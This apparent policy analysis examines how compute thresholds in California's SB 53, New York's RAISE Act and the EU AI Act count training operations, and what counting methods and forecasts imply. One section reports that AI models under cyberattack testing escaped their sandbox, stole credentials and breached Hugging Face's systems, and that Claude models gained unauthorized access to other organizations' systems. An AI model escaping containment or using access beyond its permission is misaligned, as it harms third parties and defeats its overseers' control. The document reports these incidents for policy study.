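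According to backslashN, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on X that the figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning. The state laws also count both. But Anthropic gave no totals for individual models and did not explain its accounting method, so it is unclear whether the figure includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, or the earlier training of a model that Anthropic later developed further.

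Whether a rule counts earlier training could change which models it regulates. Nesov suspects that Anthropic continues pre-training some of its existing models and releases them as new versions. Suppose a first version used 7 × 10^25 operations and each of two later versions added 2 × 10^25. Under California's SB 53, the last version's total would be 1.1 × 10^26, which is over the threshold even though no single round of training was. Kaplan's statement most naturally refers to all the training behind each model, in which case Anthropic has already added the rounds together.

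### What the disclosure means for California and the EU

A model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations is not a frontier model under SB 53, and a company that trains only models below that threshold is not a frontier developer. Anthropic is probably a frontier developer, because Kaplan's use of "most" suggests that at least one model it released in 2026 was above the threshold. The law also covers a company that has started training a model above the threshold but has not finished.

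SB 53 places its duties on developers, but the main ones concern only their frontier models, so a frontier developer's smaller models face few added requirements. A large developer must publish a safety framework for its frontier models and give the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use. Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents involving one.

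None of these duties covers a Claude model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, even if it is more capable than an older model above the threshold. The whistleblower protections come closer to a company-wide duty because they depend on who the employer is.

Lawmakers deliberately excluded foundation models below the compute threshold from the law. The California Assembly's 2025 analysis of the bill lists this exclusion among the changes made to address opposition, along with an increase in the revenue test for large developers from $100 million to $500 million.

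The disclosure matters much less under EU law, because a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations can still be well above the EU threshold of 10^25. If Nesov's old guess for Opus 4 was four times too high, the model used 7.5 × 10^25 operations, more than seven times the threshold. A leading Claude model below the threshold would have used less than a fifth of the compute in outside estimates for Google's Gemini Ultra, the largest model of 2023. Better methods might make that possible, but Anthropic has not said that any of its models used so little compute.

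EU duties also apply to each model separately, so a large model does not bring a separately trained small one under the rules, but the European Commission can designate the small one. The same Claude model could therefore be presumed to pose systemic risk in the EU and fall outside SB 53, even if both governments accepted the same compute total.

The counting rule would decide a Claude model's status in California only if the model's total were close to 10^26. For example, including synthetic data in phi-4's proportions would change the status only of models whose total, as usually counted under state law, is between roughly 8.3 × 10^25 and 10^26. Models that used "considerably less" than 10^26 would stay below the threshold either way.

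### The Hugging Face incident

McCandlish also argued that a 10^26 threshold alone can miss capable models, and referred to an incident involving Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two of its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the software separating their test environment from the internet and escaped, according to the California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a hearing. They identified Hugging Face as a possible source of the test answers, obtained login credentials and broke into part of the company's systems. They took about 17,600 actions on the internet between 9 and 13 July.

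OpenAI confirmed its role in the Hugging Face breach on 21 July. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company named GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased, more capable model, and said it had deliberately reduced their safeguards for the test.

It is less clear that the compute threshold was the reason SB 53 did not apply. California said the hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article in Mission Local. But reporting also depends on harm, which the California Assembly paper summarizes as death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. The paper describes no such harm at Hugging Face, so OpenAI would have had nothing to report under that test even if both models had been trained with 10^27 operations. The published accounts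 of the hack do not give either model's training compute.

Anthropic's incidents may illustrate McCandlish's point better. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed its past cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems after a misconfigured test environment let them reach the internet. If any of those models was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, SB 53 would not have required a report about it, no matter how much damage it had done.

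California may rely less on the compute threshold in future. In November 2026, a state report recommended mandatory baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing during training and after release (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Those recommendations are not yet law.

### Forecasts of how many models will cross the thresholds

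In spring 2025, two research groups forecast how many models would exceed the thresholds. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) projected the total compute that companies would use for AI, then divided it among models.

Kumar and Manning used a growth rate of about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of two estimates. Training compute in Epoch AI's database had grown 6.3-fold a year from 2017 to 2023, while an analysis of chip supply and investment suggested 3.4-fold. They gave the lower figure three times as much weight. They assumed that 40% of this compute would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after that, with the rest going into research experiments and running finished models.

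They then divided the training compute between large and small models as developers had from 2017 to 2023, based on 296 models. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest accounted for about 90% of training compute. The largest model's share of each year's total had mostly been between 10% and 50%, so they repeated the calculation with many values for that share.

Kumar and Manning expected that 165 models trained with more than 10^25 operations would have been released by the end of 2028, with a 90% range of 103 to 306. For 10^26 operations, they expected 81 models, with a 90% range of 45 to 148. In April 2025, there were about 30 models above the lower threshold and 2 above the higher one. They warned that these are not counts of regulated models. For example, some of the models will be available only in China, and companies that modify existing models could add to the regulated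 total.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) instead projected the compute of the largest training run from investment, chip performance per dollar and the length of the run, then estimated how many other models would come close to it. The count includes only "notable" models, such as widely used or highly cited ones. The table gives the projected number above 10^26 operations.

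| Scenario | Start of 2027 | Start of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative: investment levels off and few companies keep up | 10 | 61 |
| Median: recent trends continue | 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive: investment booms and spreads to more companies | 80 | 528 |

Epoch AI counts each new pre-training run once, however many versions a developer makes from it. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, for example, count as one model. A regulator that counted every released version separately would count many more models.

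Anthropic's disclosure suggests that both forecasts may be too high for the 10^26 threshold. Kumar and Manning put the largest model of 2023 at 5 × 10^25 operations. If the largest run had grown 4.1-fold a year since then, it would be about 3.4 × 10^27 in 2026, and every model within a factor of ten of it would have used more than 3 × 10^26. But some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier used less than 10^26.

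Evidence from Anthropic alone can't refute a forecast for the whole industry, because other developers may use more compute to reach similar results. Epoch AI had already estimated in February 2025 that xAI's Grok-3 was above 10^26. But both forecasts start from a database that relies heavily on outside estimates, and Kaplan says such estimates were too high for Claude. If they are also too high for other companies' models, Epoch AI's conservative scenario of about 10 models by the start of 2027 is more plausible than it looked in 2025. Nobody can check this properly until more developers publish their compute totals.

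### A different count or a different threshold?

Kumar and Manning's figures also give a rough idea of whether a new counting rule or a new threshold would change the status of more models. They found that when each model in one group uses ten times as much compute as each model in another, the first group also uses about ten times as much in total, so the two groups contain about the same number of models. They expected 14 to 16 new models a year to use at least a tenth as much compute as the largest training run.

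Lowering a threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 should therefore bring in about 15 more models a year, as long as the largest runs stay above 10^26. If a new rule multiplies every model's total by a factor f, about 15 × log₁₀(f) models a year will cross a fixed threshold. The forecasts for 2028 fit this estimate. About 28 models were between the two thresholds in April 2025, and 15 a year until the end of 2028 adds 55, for a total of 83. The gap between the two median forecasts is 84.

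| Change | Effect | Models that change status each year |
|---|---|---|
| Include synthetic data, in phi-4's proportions | Totals rise 1.2-fold | About 1 |
| Switch between estimation methods, with the average gap between them | Totals change 1.4-fold | About 2 |
| A much broader counting rule | Totals double | 4 or 5 |
| Correct public estimates that are three times too high | Totals fall to a third | About 7 |
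| Lower the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 | Tenfold lower line | About 15 |

Which models are regulated depends much more on the threshold than on any likely change to the counting rule. Anthropic's draft bill, with a threshold of 10^25, would probably cover many Claude models that SB 53 leaves out, whichever training stages it counted. Errors in public compute estimates could also matter more than the counting rule, if Nesov's guess for the Opus models was typical.

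The estimate assumes that a counting rule raises every total by the same factor. The main exception would be a rule that also counts the compute used to train a teacher model. Such a rule might bring more models under regulation than a tenfold lower threshold would, but no law in force includes one.

Counting rules will still decide some cases. A company with a total of 9 × 10^25 FLOP has good reason to care whether the compute used to generate synthetic data counts, even if only one or two models a year are in that position.

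### Is compute still a useful first filter?

Critics of compute thresholds object that they measure how much computation went into training a model, while the law is meant to address what the model can do. Better training methods achieve the same capability with fewer operations, so over time more capable models fall below a fixed threshold. Kaplan's article supports this objection by attributing most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years to algorithmic progress, although it also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

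Data from OpenAI suggest the same, though less conclusively. In November 2026, the company published the pretraining loss of 13 models released since 2022. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code, so lower is better. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the logarithm of this loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

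Steady growth in compute would not normally produce such a jump, because each further reduction in loss takes more compute than the last. The jump could have come from better methods, a sudden move to much larger training runs, or training data that more closely resembled OpenAI's code. The loss figures alone don't show which of these happened.

Heim and Koessler reply that compute only has to pick out the models that deserve a closer look. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written soon after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, similarly argues that thorough tests for dangerous capabilities are expensive and that requiring them for every new model would hurt start-ups most.

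Later tests will clear the harmless models that a first filter catches, but they won't examine a dangerous model that it misses, so a miss is the worse error. Transformer thought dangerous misses were unlikely because the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. It suggested setting the threshold between the compute used for GPT-4 and that expected for GPT-5, and raising it if the models above it proved safe.

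By that standard, 10^26 is now too high. It misses some Claude models that were among the most capable available when Anthropic released them. A threshold of 10^25 still works better as a filter, because those models probably exceed it, but further efficiency gains would weaken it too.

Compute can still be a reasonable way to compare models from the same period, even when a threshold chosen in 2023 no longer separates the most capable models from the rest. If Nesov is right that the Mythos and Fable models used more than 10^26 operations, Anthropic's strongest models are still among those that took the most compute.

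Nesov uses guessed figures to show how quickly a fixed threshold could go out of date. If Fable 5.0 needed 3 × 10^26 operations, and methods developed in 2026 make each operation about three times as effective, a new model of the same ability would need only 10^26. That is not above the American threshold, so the law would not cover the new model.

Compute counts can also be a poor measure of the capability a model gains from reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had similar pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Heim and Koessler's advice to leave post-training out of the count is therefore outdated. Including it would only partly solve the problem, because reasoning training for o1, o3's predecessor, may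 have taken less than a tenth as much compute as pre-training.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies stop at agreed levels of pre-training loss and other measures until they can better understand and monitor their models. A limit on loss would account for better pre-training methods, which a count of operations misses. But Kaplan notes that pre-training loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning at all. Companies held to such a limit would have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning instead, as Lorica reports from Kaplan's article. A limit on pre-training compute alone would create the same incentive.

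The forecasts are a reason to raise a compute threshold, because a regulator might otherwise have to deal with hundreds of models, while gains in efficiency are a reason to lower it. Kumar and Manning consider a threshold set at one tenth of the compute used in the largest training run, which would catch a steady 14 to 16 models a year. But if one company trained a model with 2 × 10^27 operations, the threshold would rise to 2 × 10^26, and the most efficient Claude models would be even further below it. The FRONTIER Act has a similar weakness, because it would let officials raise its threshold but not lower it.

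Another option, from versions of SB 1047, was to cover any model with capabilities similar to those of models above the compute threshold, which Transformer calls "a bit of a fudge". A regulator would have to choose tests for similar capabilities and keep replacing them as models improve. The Commission's power to designate models below 10^25 achieves much the same result case by case, without requiring every small developer to run the tests.

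## What does it cost a developer to keep several counts?

A developer that sells a model in both Europe and the United States has to calculate at least two totals, even if both fall on the same side of every threshold. It has to pay engineers to record the computing and calculate the totals, and lawyers to decide what unclear wording includes. If a total exceeds a threshold, the developer also has to pay for the safety and disclosure duties that follow. Those duties are probably the largest cost, but different counting rules add to them only when a model exceeds a threshold under one rule and would not under another.

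### What each law asks for, and when

The EU's requirements start earliest. The European Commission expects developers to estimate a model's cumulative compute before the large pre-training run begins. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 operations or learning that it will reach them, so the notice can be due months before training ends. If the first estimate is below 10^25, the developer must keep tracking compute throughout the model's life.

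In the notification, the developer has to give the estimated total to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explain how it calculated the total, including any approximations. Two figures suggest more precision than the permitted 30% error supports.

The Act also requires technical documentation for smaller general-purpose models, unless they are open-source, and under Annex XI this must include the computing resources used in training. The Commission's narrower count, which covers only parameter updates, seems the natural one to use there. A single model may therefore need two EU totals, a broad one to compare with 10^25 and a narrow one for the documentation.

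California doesn't require developers to report a compute figure. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a frontier developer's report on a new model must include a website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also include summaries of their risk assessments. A company that decides its model is below 10^26 operations files nothing and doesn't have to explain its reasoning.

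The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act, requires the same contents in New York's report. It also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with the state's new AI office. The statement must name the company, its main owners and its contacts, and include any other information the office requires, so the office could ask for a compute total without new legislation.

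| | EU, above 10^25 | California, above 10^26 | New York, above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the main training run | Compute estimate | Nothing specific | Disclosure statement (large developers) |
| On reaching the threshold, or expecting to | Notification within two weeks, with total and method | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |
| At release | Technical documentation | Transparency report | Transparency report |
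| Afterwards | Continuous risk assessment and compute tracking | Yearly framework review and, usually, quarterly risk summaries (large developers) | Same as California, plus a new disclosure statement every two years |
| After a serious incident | Report without undue delay | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours |
| Compute figure | Yes | No | Only if the office asks |

Much of this work overlaps. The law firm Freshfields thinks companies that already meet the EU's duties for general-purpose models are well placed to meet California's. New York also charges large developers a share of the cost of administering its act.

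### The penalties for a wrong count

A company that undercounts its training compute risks missing a duty it didn't know it had. None of these laws fines a company for the counting error itself.

In the EU, the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. If a developer breaches the Act by failing to notify the Commission, its duties run from the moment the model met the threshold, so one careless count can lead to several breaches at once. The Act allows fines only for intentional or negligent breaches, so a careful, documented estimate is a good defence. A developer that disputes the classification must still meet its duties while the Commission considers its arguments.

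California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only large frontier developers are liable, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025). New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A large developer that wrongly concluded its three models were below the threshold might fail to publish a framework and three model reports. If each missing document counted as a separate violation, the developer would owe at most $4 million in California and $10 million in New York. New York's limits were ten times as high before the RAISE Act was amended, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

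A missing disclosure statement in New York costs a further $1,000 a day, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act enters into force with grace period*. The federal FRONTIER Act would allow much higher civil penalties, up to $1 million per violation per day, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the bill, *HR9925*.

Both state laws excuse some false statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith, but neither has an exception for a good-faith miscount. A court would have to consider the error when judging the severity of the violation. Three business groups objected that California could impose a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error" and asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes. Lawmakers did not add a correction period, which would have suited compute counts well because two careful engineers can disagree by more than the distance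 to the threshold.

### What the official estimates measured

The only official estimate of developers' own work here comes from the Commerce Department's abandoned reporting proposal, published in the Federal Register (2024). The department expected the survey to take 5,000 hours a year across all respondents and thought zero to 15 companies exceeded its thresholds. It gave no cost in dollars.

In *Comments to BIS on Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models* (2024), the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, calculates that the estimate comes to 333 hours for each of 15 companies. It says this "vastly underestimates" the time involved but doesn't offer another number.

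Counting compute would have taken a small part of those hours, because the survey also covered security measures, ownership of model parameters, the results of safety tests and large computing clusters. After each quarterly report, companies would have had 30 days to answer the department's questions and seven days to provide any clarification.

At an assumed $150 an hour, 333 hours cost about $50,000. Training a model with 10^26 operations costs about $139 million at the chip speed and rental price used earlier for New York's original cost test. Even if the true burden were ten times the official estimate, it would be less than 0.4% of the training cost. For a company near the EU threshold, where training costs about $14 million, it would be less than 4%.

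CCIA also found the definition of training unclear and asked for a list of excluded activities and consistent guidance on measuring compute. The proposal defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power. Its only instruction on arithmetic was to count a combined multiplication and addition as two operations.

California's fiscal analyses estimated costs to the state, not to developers. In August 2025, the Assembly's Appropriations Committee reported that the Department of Justice expected to need $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, mainly for eight staff. That estimate was for an earlier version of SB 53, which gave the department more work. For the later version, the September floor analysis put the Office of Emergency Services' costs in the low millions of dollars a year.

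The analysis also put the Department of Technology's costs at perhaps hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. This is the closest estimate to a cost of counting, because the department must recommend each year whether to update the definition of a frontier model. But none of these estimates separates the cost of keeping different counts from other costs.

### When the original total is a secret

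A hypothetical Texas company downloads an open model with 300 billion parameters, all active for every token. It plans to fine-tune the model with 4 × 10^24 operations and sell the result in Europe. The original developer hasn't published the number of training tokens and doesn't answer its emails.

In the EU, the one-third test determines whether the company becomes the provider of the modified model. The company first has to try to estimate the original model's total, because the Commission's fixed substitute is a last resort. If comparable models were trained on 10 to 40 trillion tokens, the rule of 6 gives 1.8 × 10^25 to 7.2 × 10^25 operations for pre-training. A third of the lowest figure is 6 × 10^24, which is more than the company plans to use. Any reinforcement learning or private synthetic data in the original would raise that limit.

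The company therefore seems not to be a provider, but its range is much wider than the 30% margin the guidelines allow for estimates. The Commission could decide that the range doesn't count as an estimate and apply the substitute threshold of about 3.3 × 10^24, which would make the company a provider. Accepting the range would be more sensible, because every figure in it leads to the same result. Still, the company would want a lawyer's opinion before relying on the range. It could also cut its fine-tuning by a fifth, to 3.2 × 10^24, which is below the substitute threshold, and accept a less thoroughly trained model.

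If the company did become a provider, its model would probably inherit the original's systemic-risk status. The company would then have to notify the Commission within two weeks, appoint a representative in the EU, and assess and reduce the model's risks. It could complete the notification without the missing total, because it would report the figure that triggered the duty, which here is its own 4.0 × 10^24.

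US state law is easier for this company. In *CA's SB 53, EU AI Act are both governance frameworks*, Fine considers it unrealistic that fine-tuning would take such a company to California's threshold. That is right if the law counts only the company's own operations, as the wording in California and New York suggests, because its 4 × 10^24 operations are just 4% of the 10^26 threshold. The original model's total then doesn't matter, and the company files nothing. Illinois's looser wording might justify a second legal opinion.

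Recording its own compute costs this company almost nothing. Most of the expense is in researching someone else's model and paying for legal advice.

### One log, several totals

AI companies often object to a patchwork of state rules. Anthropic supported SB 53 but told California's legislature that it would prefer federal regulation. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), writing for the law firm Wiley, describe New York's act as yet another unique state standard. The complaint is fair for incident reports, which have different deadlines in different states. It is weaker for compute, because California, New York and Illinois word their counting rules in nearly the same way, so one total will usually work for all three. The main difference in counting rules is between the states and the EU.

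Even there, a developer can calculate every total from one detailed log of computing jobs, because each rule adds up operations from some list of activities. The table shows such a log for the example model, assuming that the developer repeated forward passes to save memory.

| Log entry | Operations | EU | States, usual reading | States, strictest plausible reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 4.8 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
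| Fine-tuning | 0.2 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.0 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Teacher writes synthetic data | 3.0 × 10^25 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Repeated forward passes | 2.0 × 10^25 | No | No | Yes |
| **Total** | | **1.1 × 10^26** | **8.0 × 10^25** | **1.3 × 10^26** |

The log would need to record each job's chips, running time, utilization, number format, model and stage of training. Linking every generated dataset to the job that produced it would be harder, because a developer may train on a dataset years after generating it, or change whether the EU counts it by publishing it later. If another company's model wrote the data, the developer has to estimate the compute from the number of tokens. Developers may also have to reconstruct some records for older models, although the EU gives them until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market before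 August 2025.

A developer that already schedules and pays for chips job by job has most of this information. Setting up the log is then largely a one-time expense, and the developer can get each extra total by choosing which rows to add up.

The developer can't learn from the log which rows the law includes, so it still has to pay for legal advice. In the example, the state total is either below the threshold or well above it, depending on how the law is read, and no California agency can give a binding answer. Good records could make the decision more uncomfortable, because a company that has calculated 1.3 × 10^26 would struggle to claim later that it didn't know its model might be covered. A developer whose strictest total is 4 × 10^25 doesn't need that advice in California, since no reading would bring its model under the law.

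## What common counting methods have been proposed?

A developer with a detailed log can calculate every total, but somebody still has to decide which rows to count. The large AI companies' industry body has proposed a fairly narrow count. Casper and colleagues proposed a much broader one in their 2025 paper on cost and compute accounting. For the example model, the broad count is almost three times the narrow one, and the American threshold lies between them.

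### The industry's method

*Measuring Training Compute*, a short 2024 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, makes seven recommendations. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in 2023, so the method comes from companies that the thresholds are meant to cover. These companies benefit from rules that keep totals low and counting cheap. The Forum cites "expert consensus" for its recommendations and publishes no measurements to support them, but it gives reasons for most.

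The Forum's proposal would count every numerical operation equally, whether floating-point or integer and whatever its precision. The Forum reasons that the number of operations is the main driver of a model's capabilities, even though operations in different formats put different loads on the hardware.

The Forum accepts two ways of estimating compute, a formula based on the model's design and a hardware estimate. It considers the formula more precise and often preferable. A company could start with the hardware estimate and use the formula only if the first result is close to a threshold. But the Forum's hardware estimate multiplies chip-days by peak speed without adjusting for utilization. For the example model's pre-training, that gives 1.2 × 10^26 operations instead of 4.8 × 10^25, so the hardware estimate works only as a first check.

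Forward passes that a developer repeats to save memory would not count. They recompute information that the computer could have stored, and they don't make the model more capable.

Discarded versions and branches would not count either, because the final model doesn't explicitly include information from them. This reasoning is less convincing when a developer trains several versions so it can choose one. If the developer of the example model ran its reinforcement learning five times from the same starting point and kept the best result, it would have used 2.0 × 10^26 operations, but the Forum's total would still be 8.0 × 10^25. The European Commission counts discarded synthetic samples because the developer needed all of them to find the good ones, and the same argument could apply to discarded branches.

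The Forum also treats separately trained models as a single model if a developer joins them and then trains them further together, and all the computation counts toward its total. If the models only work side by side, like a chatbot and a separate safety filter, each has its own total. For example, a developer might attach an image model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations to a language model trained with 9 × 10^25, then train the two together with another 8 × 10^24. The combined model's total would be 1.03 × 10^26, above the American threshold. Without the joint training, both models would be below it.

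Developers could use approximations that together change the total by less than 5%, such as leaving out the small calculations that rescale numbers between layers. This allowance is narrower than the Commission's 30% margin, which covers all the uncertainty in an estimate. In the example, attention adds 7% to pre-training, or about 4% of the 8.0 × 10^25 total. The developer could ignore attention in pre-training, but would then have almost none of the 5% left for ignoring it in reinforcement learning too.

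Finally, the Forum recommends that if several variants of one foundation model exceed a threshold, the developer should report only the best one in each period, for example every six months. The Forum argues that assessing every variant would be extremely expensive and add little information. However, the developer could choose how to define "best", including by its own private benchmarks. Reporting the other variants would be voluntary, so a company might report its strongest general assistant and leave out a variant trained to find software flaws, even if that variant were more dangerous.

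The brief does not list training stages. It treats post-trained models as variants of a foundation model, which suggests that post-training counts. But it has no rule for generating synthetic data, training a teacher model, or generating answers during reinforcement learning. These stages now account for much of the difference between the compute totals under different laws.

### A count of everything behind the model

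In early 2025, Casper and colleagues knew of no openly available guidelines other than the Forum's, and they noted that the Forum represents industry interests. Their own principles cover development cost as well as compute. They aimed to leave developers fewer ways to game a threshold, to avoid discouraging work that reduces risk, and to let different companies and governments apply the same rules consistently.

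The scope is broad because of the first aim. If only the final model's training counts, a developer can do the compute-intensive work on another model (the "teacher") and transfer the results. Casper and colleagues therefore include the compute used to generate synthetic data and to train the teacher.

They leave out the compute that other companies used to train free open models, because a developer that downloads one has not paid for that training and may not know how much compute it took. If a start-up downloads an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with another 10^24, its total is 10^24. If it had trained the original itself, its total would be 2.01 × 10^26.

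The suggested six-month wait for a company's own open models would stop it from publishing a teacher model just before training the student. But developers plan large models more than six months ahead, so a company could publish the teacher and wait. Publishing would also give competitors the teacher, which is probably a stronger deterrent than the delay.

The second aim is a good reason to leave safety testing out of the count. If red-teaming added to the total, a company just below a threshold would have an incentive to do less of it. The Commission already excludes tests that only diagnose problems, but it counts training a model to refuse dangerous requests. Excluding that training too would be harder, because developers often teach a model to refuse and to be helpful in the same run.

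### Weighting operations by number format

Both of these methods add up operations without adjusting for their type. A proposal on an online forum would instead convert each operation to "standard FLOPs". An 8-bit floating-point multiplication would count as 1.0 and a 16-bit one as 1.2, because the more precise calculation might contribute slightly more to training.

Under these weights, a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would count as 9 × 10^25 if its developer used 8-bit numbers and 1.08 × 10^26 if it used 16-bit numbers. Only the 16-bit total would exceed the American threshold.

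The proposal offers its weights as negotiable examples, and there is no agreed evidence for them. It suggests setting them by comparing how well models predict text after training runs that differ only in number format. Erben and colleagues think format makes only a marginal difference when the number of operations is the same. Even if the 20% difference were right, it would be smaller than the error the Commission allows. A developer would also need to know how many operations it performed in each format, and many training runs mix several. Weighting seems to add work without making the total much more informative.

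This proposal is even broader than that of Casper and colleagues. Developers would have to trace every input back to before September 2021, including earlier models that wrote any of the training data, the models behind those models, and so on. A developer could stop tracing only if it started with random parameters and used data that provably existed before that date. That would be impractical for a model trained on recent web pages, because nobody can reliably identify which pages a model wrote, or which model wrote them.

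### Later proposals

Erben and colleagues wrote a third full method for the Commission's Joint Research Centre in 2025. They started from the Forum's brief, which they considered a useful baseline with industry support, but found that it needed additions to cover "cumulative" compute. Their method counts a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state.

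Under this test, the compute used to generate synthetic data does not count if other models could use the data. Erben and colleagues reasonably want to treat a company that generates its own data the same as one that buys it. But their method counts a teacher model's compute if the teacher provides probabilities for each possible next token, and excludes it if the teacher provides text. In the example, the teacher could produce these probabilities for 15 trillion tokens with the same 3.0 × 10^25 operations that it used to write them. The student's total would be 1.1 × 10^26 operations with the probabilities and 8.0 × 10^25 with the text. Like the text, the probabilities could be saved and reused for another student, so the reason for treating them differently is weak.

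One proposed method for merged models would count shared pre-training once and then add the compute unique to each branch. This avoids double counting, which the Commission's annex does not rule out.

They would also require developers to estimate compute from both the hardware and the model's design, then average the results. They specify the geometric mean in the main text of their study but the harmonic mean, which is slightly lower, in the annex. If the two estimates were 8.5 × 10^25 and 1.19 × 10^26, the geometric mean would be about 1.01 × 10^26 and the harmonic mean about 9.9 × 10^25, so only the geometric mean would put the model over the American threshold.

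According to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, the South Korean government's AI safety guidelines offer three ways to measure cumulative compute: theoretical calculation, statistical estimation and hardware logs. The Korean law firm BKL says the guidelines also cover which components count and when to assess the total. The Korean threshold is 10^26 operations or more, while the American laws require more than 10^26, so a model with exactly 10^26 operations would fall under the Korean rules but not the American laws.

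No international standards body appears to have published a draft standard for counting training compute. The closest document is a June 2026 publication by the International Organization for Standardization, which describes it as guidance on the factors that make training more or less efficient (ISO, 2026). It could help a developer compare two ways of training a model, but it does not provide a method for deciding whether a teacher model's operations count toward the student model's total.

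National AI institutes have focused on measuring what models can do. NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations* announced a shared list of evaluation practices from a ten-member network that includes the EU, South Korea and the United States. The list covers capability tests, so it doesn't help with counting operations.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a count for a whole company instead of a single model. Each company would log all its computing in chip-hours and label each job by purpose, such as research or serving customers. The aim is to check whether companies are shifting computing away from making models more capable. The proposal counts chip-hours instead of operations and does not produce a total for each model, but the log would record the model and chip type for each job, so a developer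 could reuse much of it to estimate training compute.

### The example model under each method

The table applies the methods to the example model, whose own training and post-training took 8.0 × 10^25 operations. Generating synthetic data with its teacher model took 3.0 × 10^25 operations, and training the teacher took 1.2 × 10^26.

| Method | What it adds to the model's own training | Total | Above 10^26? |
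|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum, most natural reading | Nothing | 8.0 × 10^25 | No |
| Erben and colleagues | Nothing, because the teacher's text is reusable | 8.0 × 10^25 | No |
| European Commission's annex | The teacher's writing | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Casper and colleagues | The teacher's writing and training | 2.3 × 10^26 | Yes |
| "Standard FLOPs", all in 16-bit | The same, multiplied by 1.2, plus any earlier models behind the teacher | At least 2.8 × 10^26 | Yes |

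The Forum's total is less certain than it looks in the table. A company could argue that generating answers in reinforcement learning is not training, which would lower the total to 6.0 × 10^25. A regulator could argue that writing synthetic data is part of training, which would raise it to 1.1 × 10^26. Even if every government adopted the brief as it stands, developers and regulators would still disagree about whether this model exceeds the American threshold.

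None of these totals includes the operations a model performs for users after release. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing compute thresholds and finds that none attaches duties to those operations.

### Fit with EU and California rules

The Forum's rules on arithmetic are close to the Commission's. Both count operations equally regardless of precision, accept either estimation method, and exclude repeated forward passes. The main conflict is over integer operations, which the Forum and California count but the EU threshold does not. California's law, read literally, also includes repeated passes, so adopting the Forum's rule there could lower some totals. The rule on reporting only the best variant has no basis in either law.

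The larger differences concern other models that contribute to the final one.

| Computation | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues | EU annex | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating private synthetic data | No rule | Counts | Counts | No rule; probably excluded if done before training |
| Training the developer's own teacher | No rule | Counts | Excluded | No rule; probably excluded if the student has fresh parameters |
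| Training another company's open base model | No specific rule | Exempt | Counts toward the modified model's total | Counts toward the model, but probably not toward the new developer's own total |

Casper and colleagues agree with the EU on how to treat private synthetic data, and are closer to California on how to treat another company's open model. Counting the compute used to train a teacher model matches neither the EU's approach nor California's.

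The EU annex and the Forum's brief share enough arithmetic to form the basis of a common method. The brief has no rule on synthetic data, and this gap is a bigger obstacle than any disagreement over number formats or repeated passes.

### How easy each method is to use

The Forum's method is the easiest to apply because a developer mostly needs records of one model's training. Casper and colleagues would also require records of the models that helped produce it, some of which may be several years old. They accept estimates, so a company that trained its own teacher model can manage this requirement.

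Counting the operations a teacher performs for its student is not especially difficult. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026), a study of small language models, uses this formula:

C = 6N<sub>s</sub>D + 2N<sub>t</sub>D + 2N<sub>s</sub>D<sub>gen</sub>

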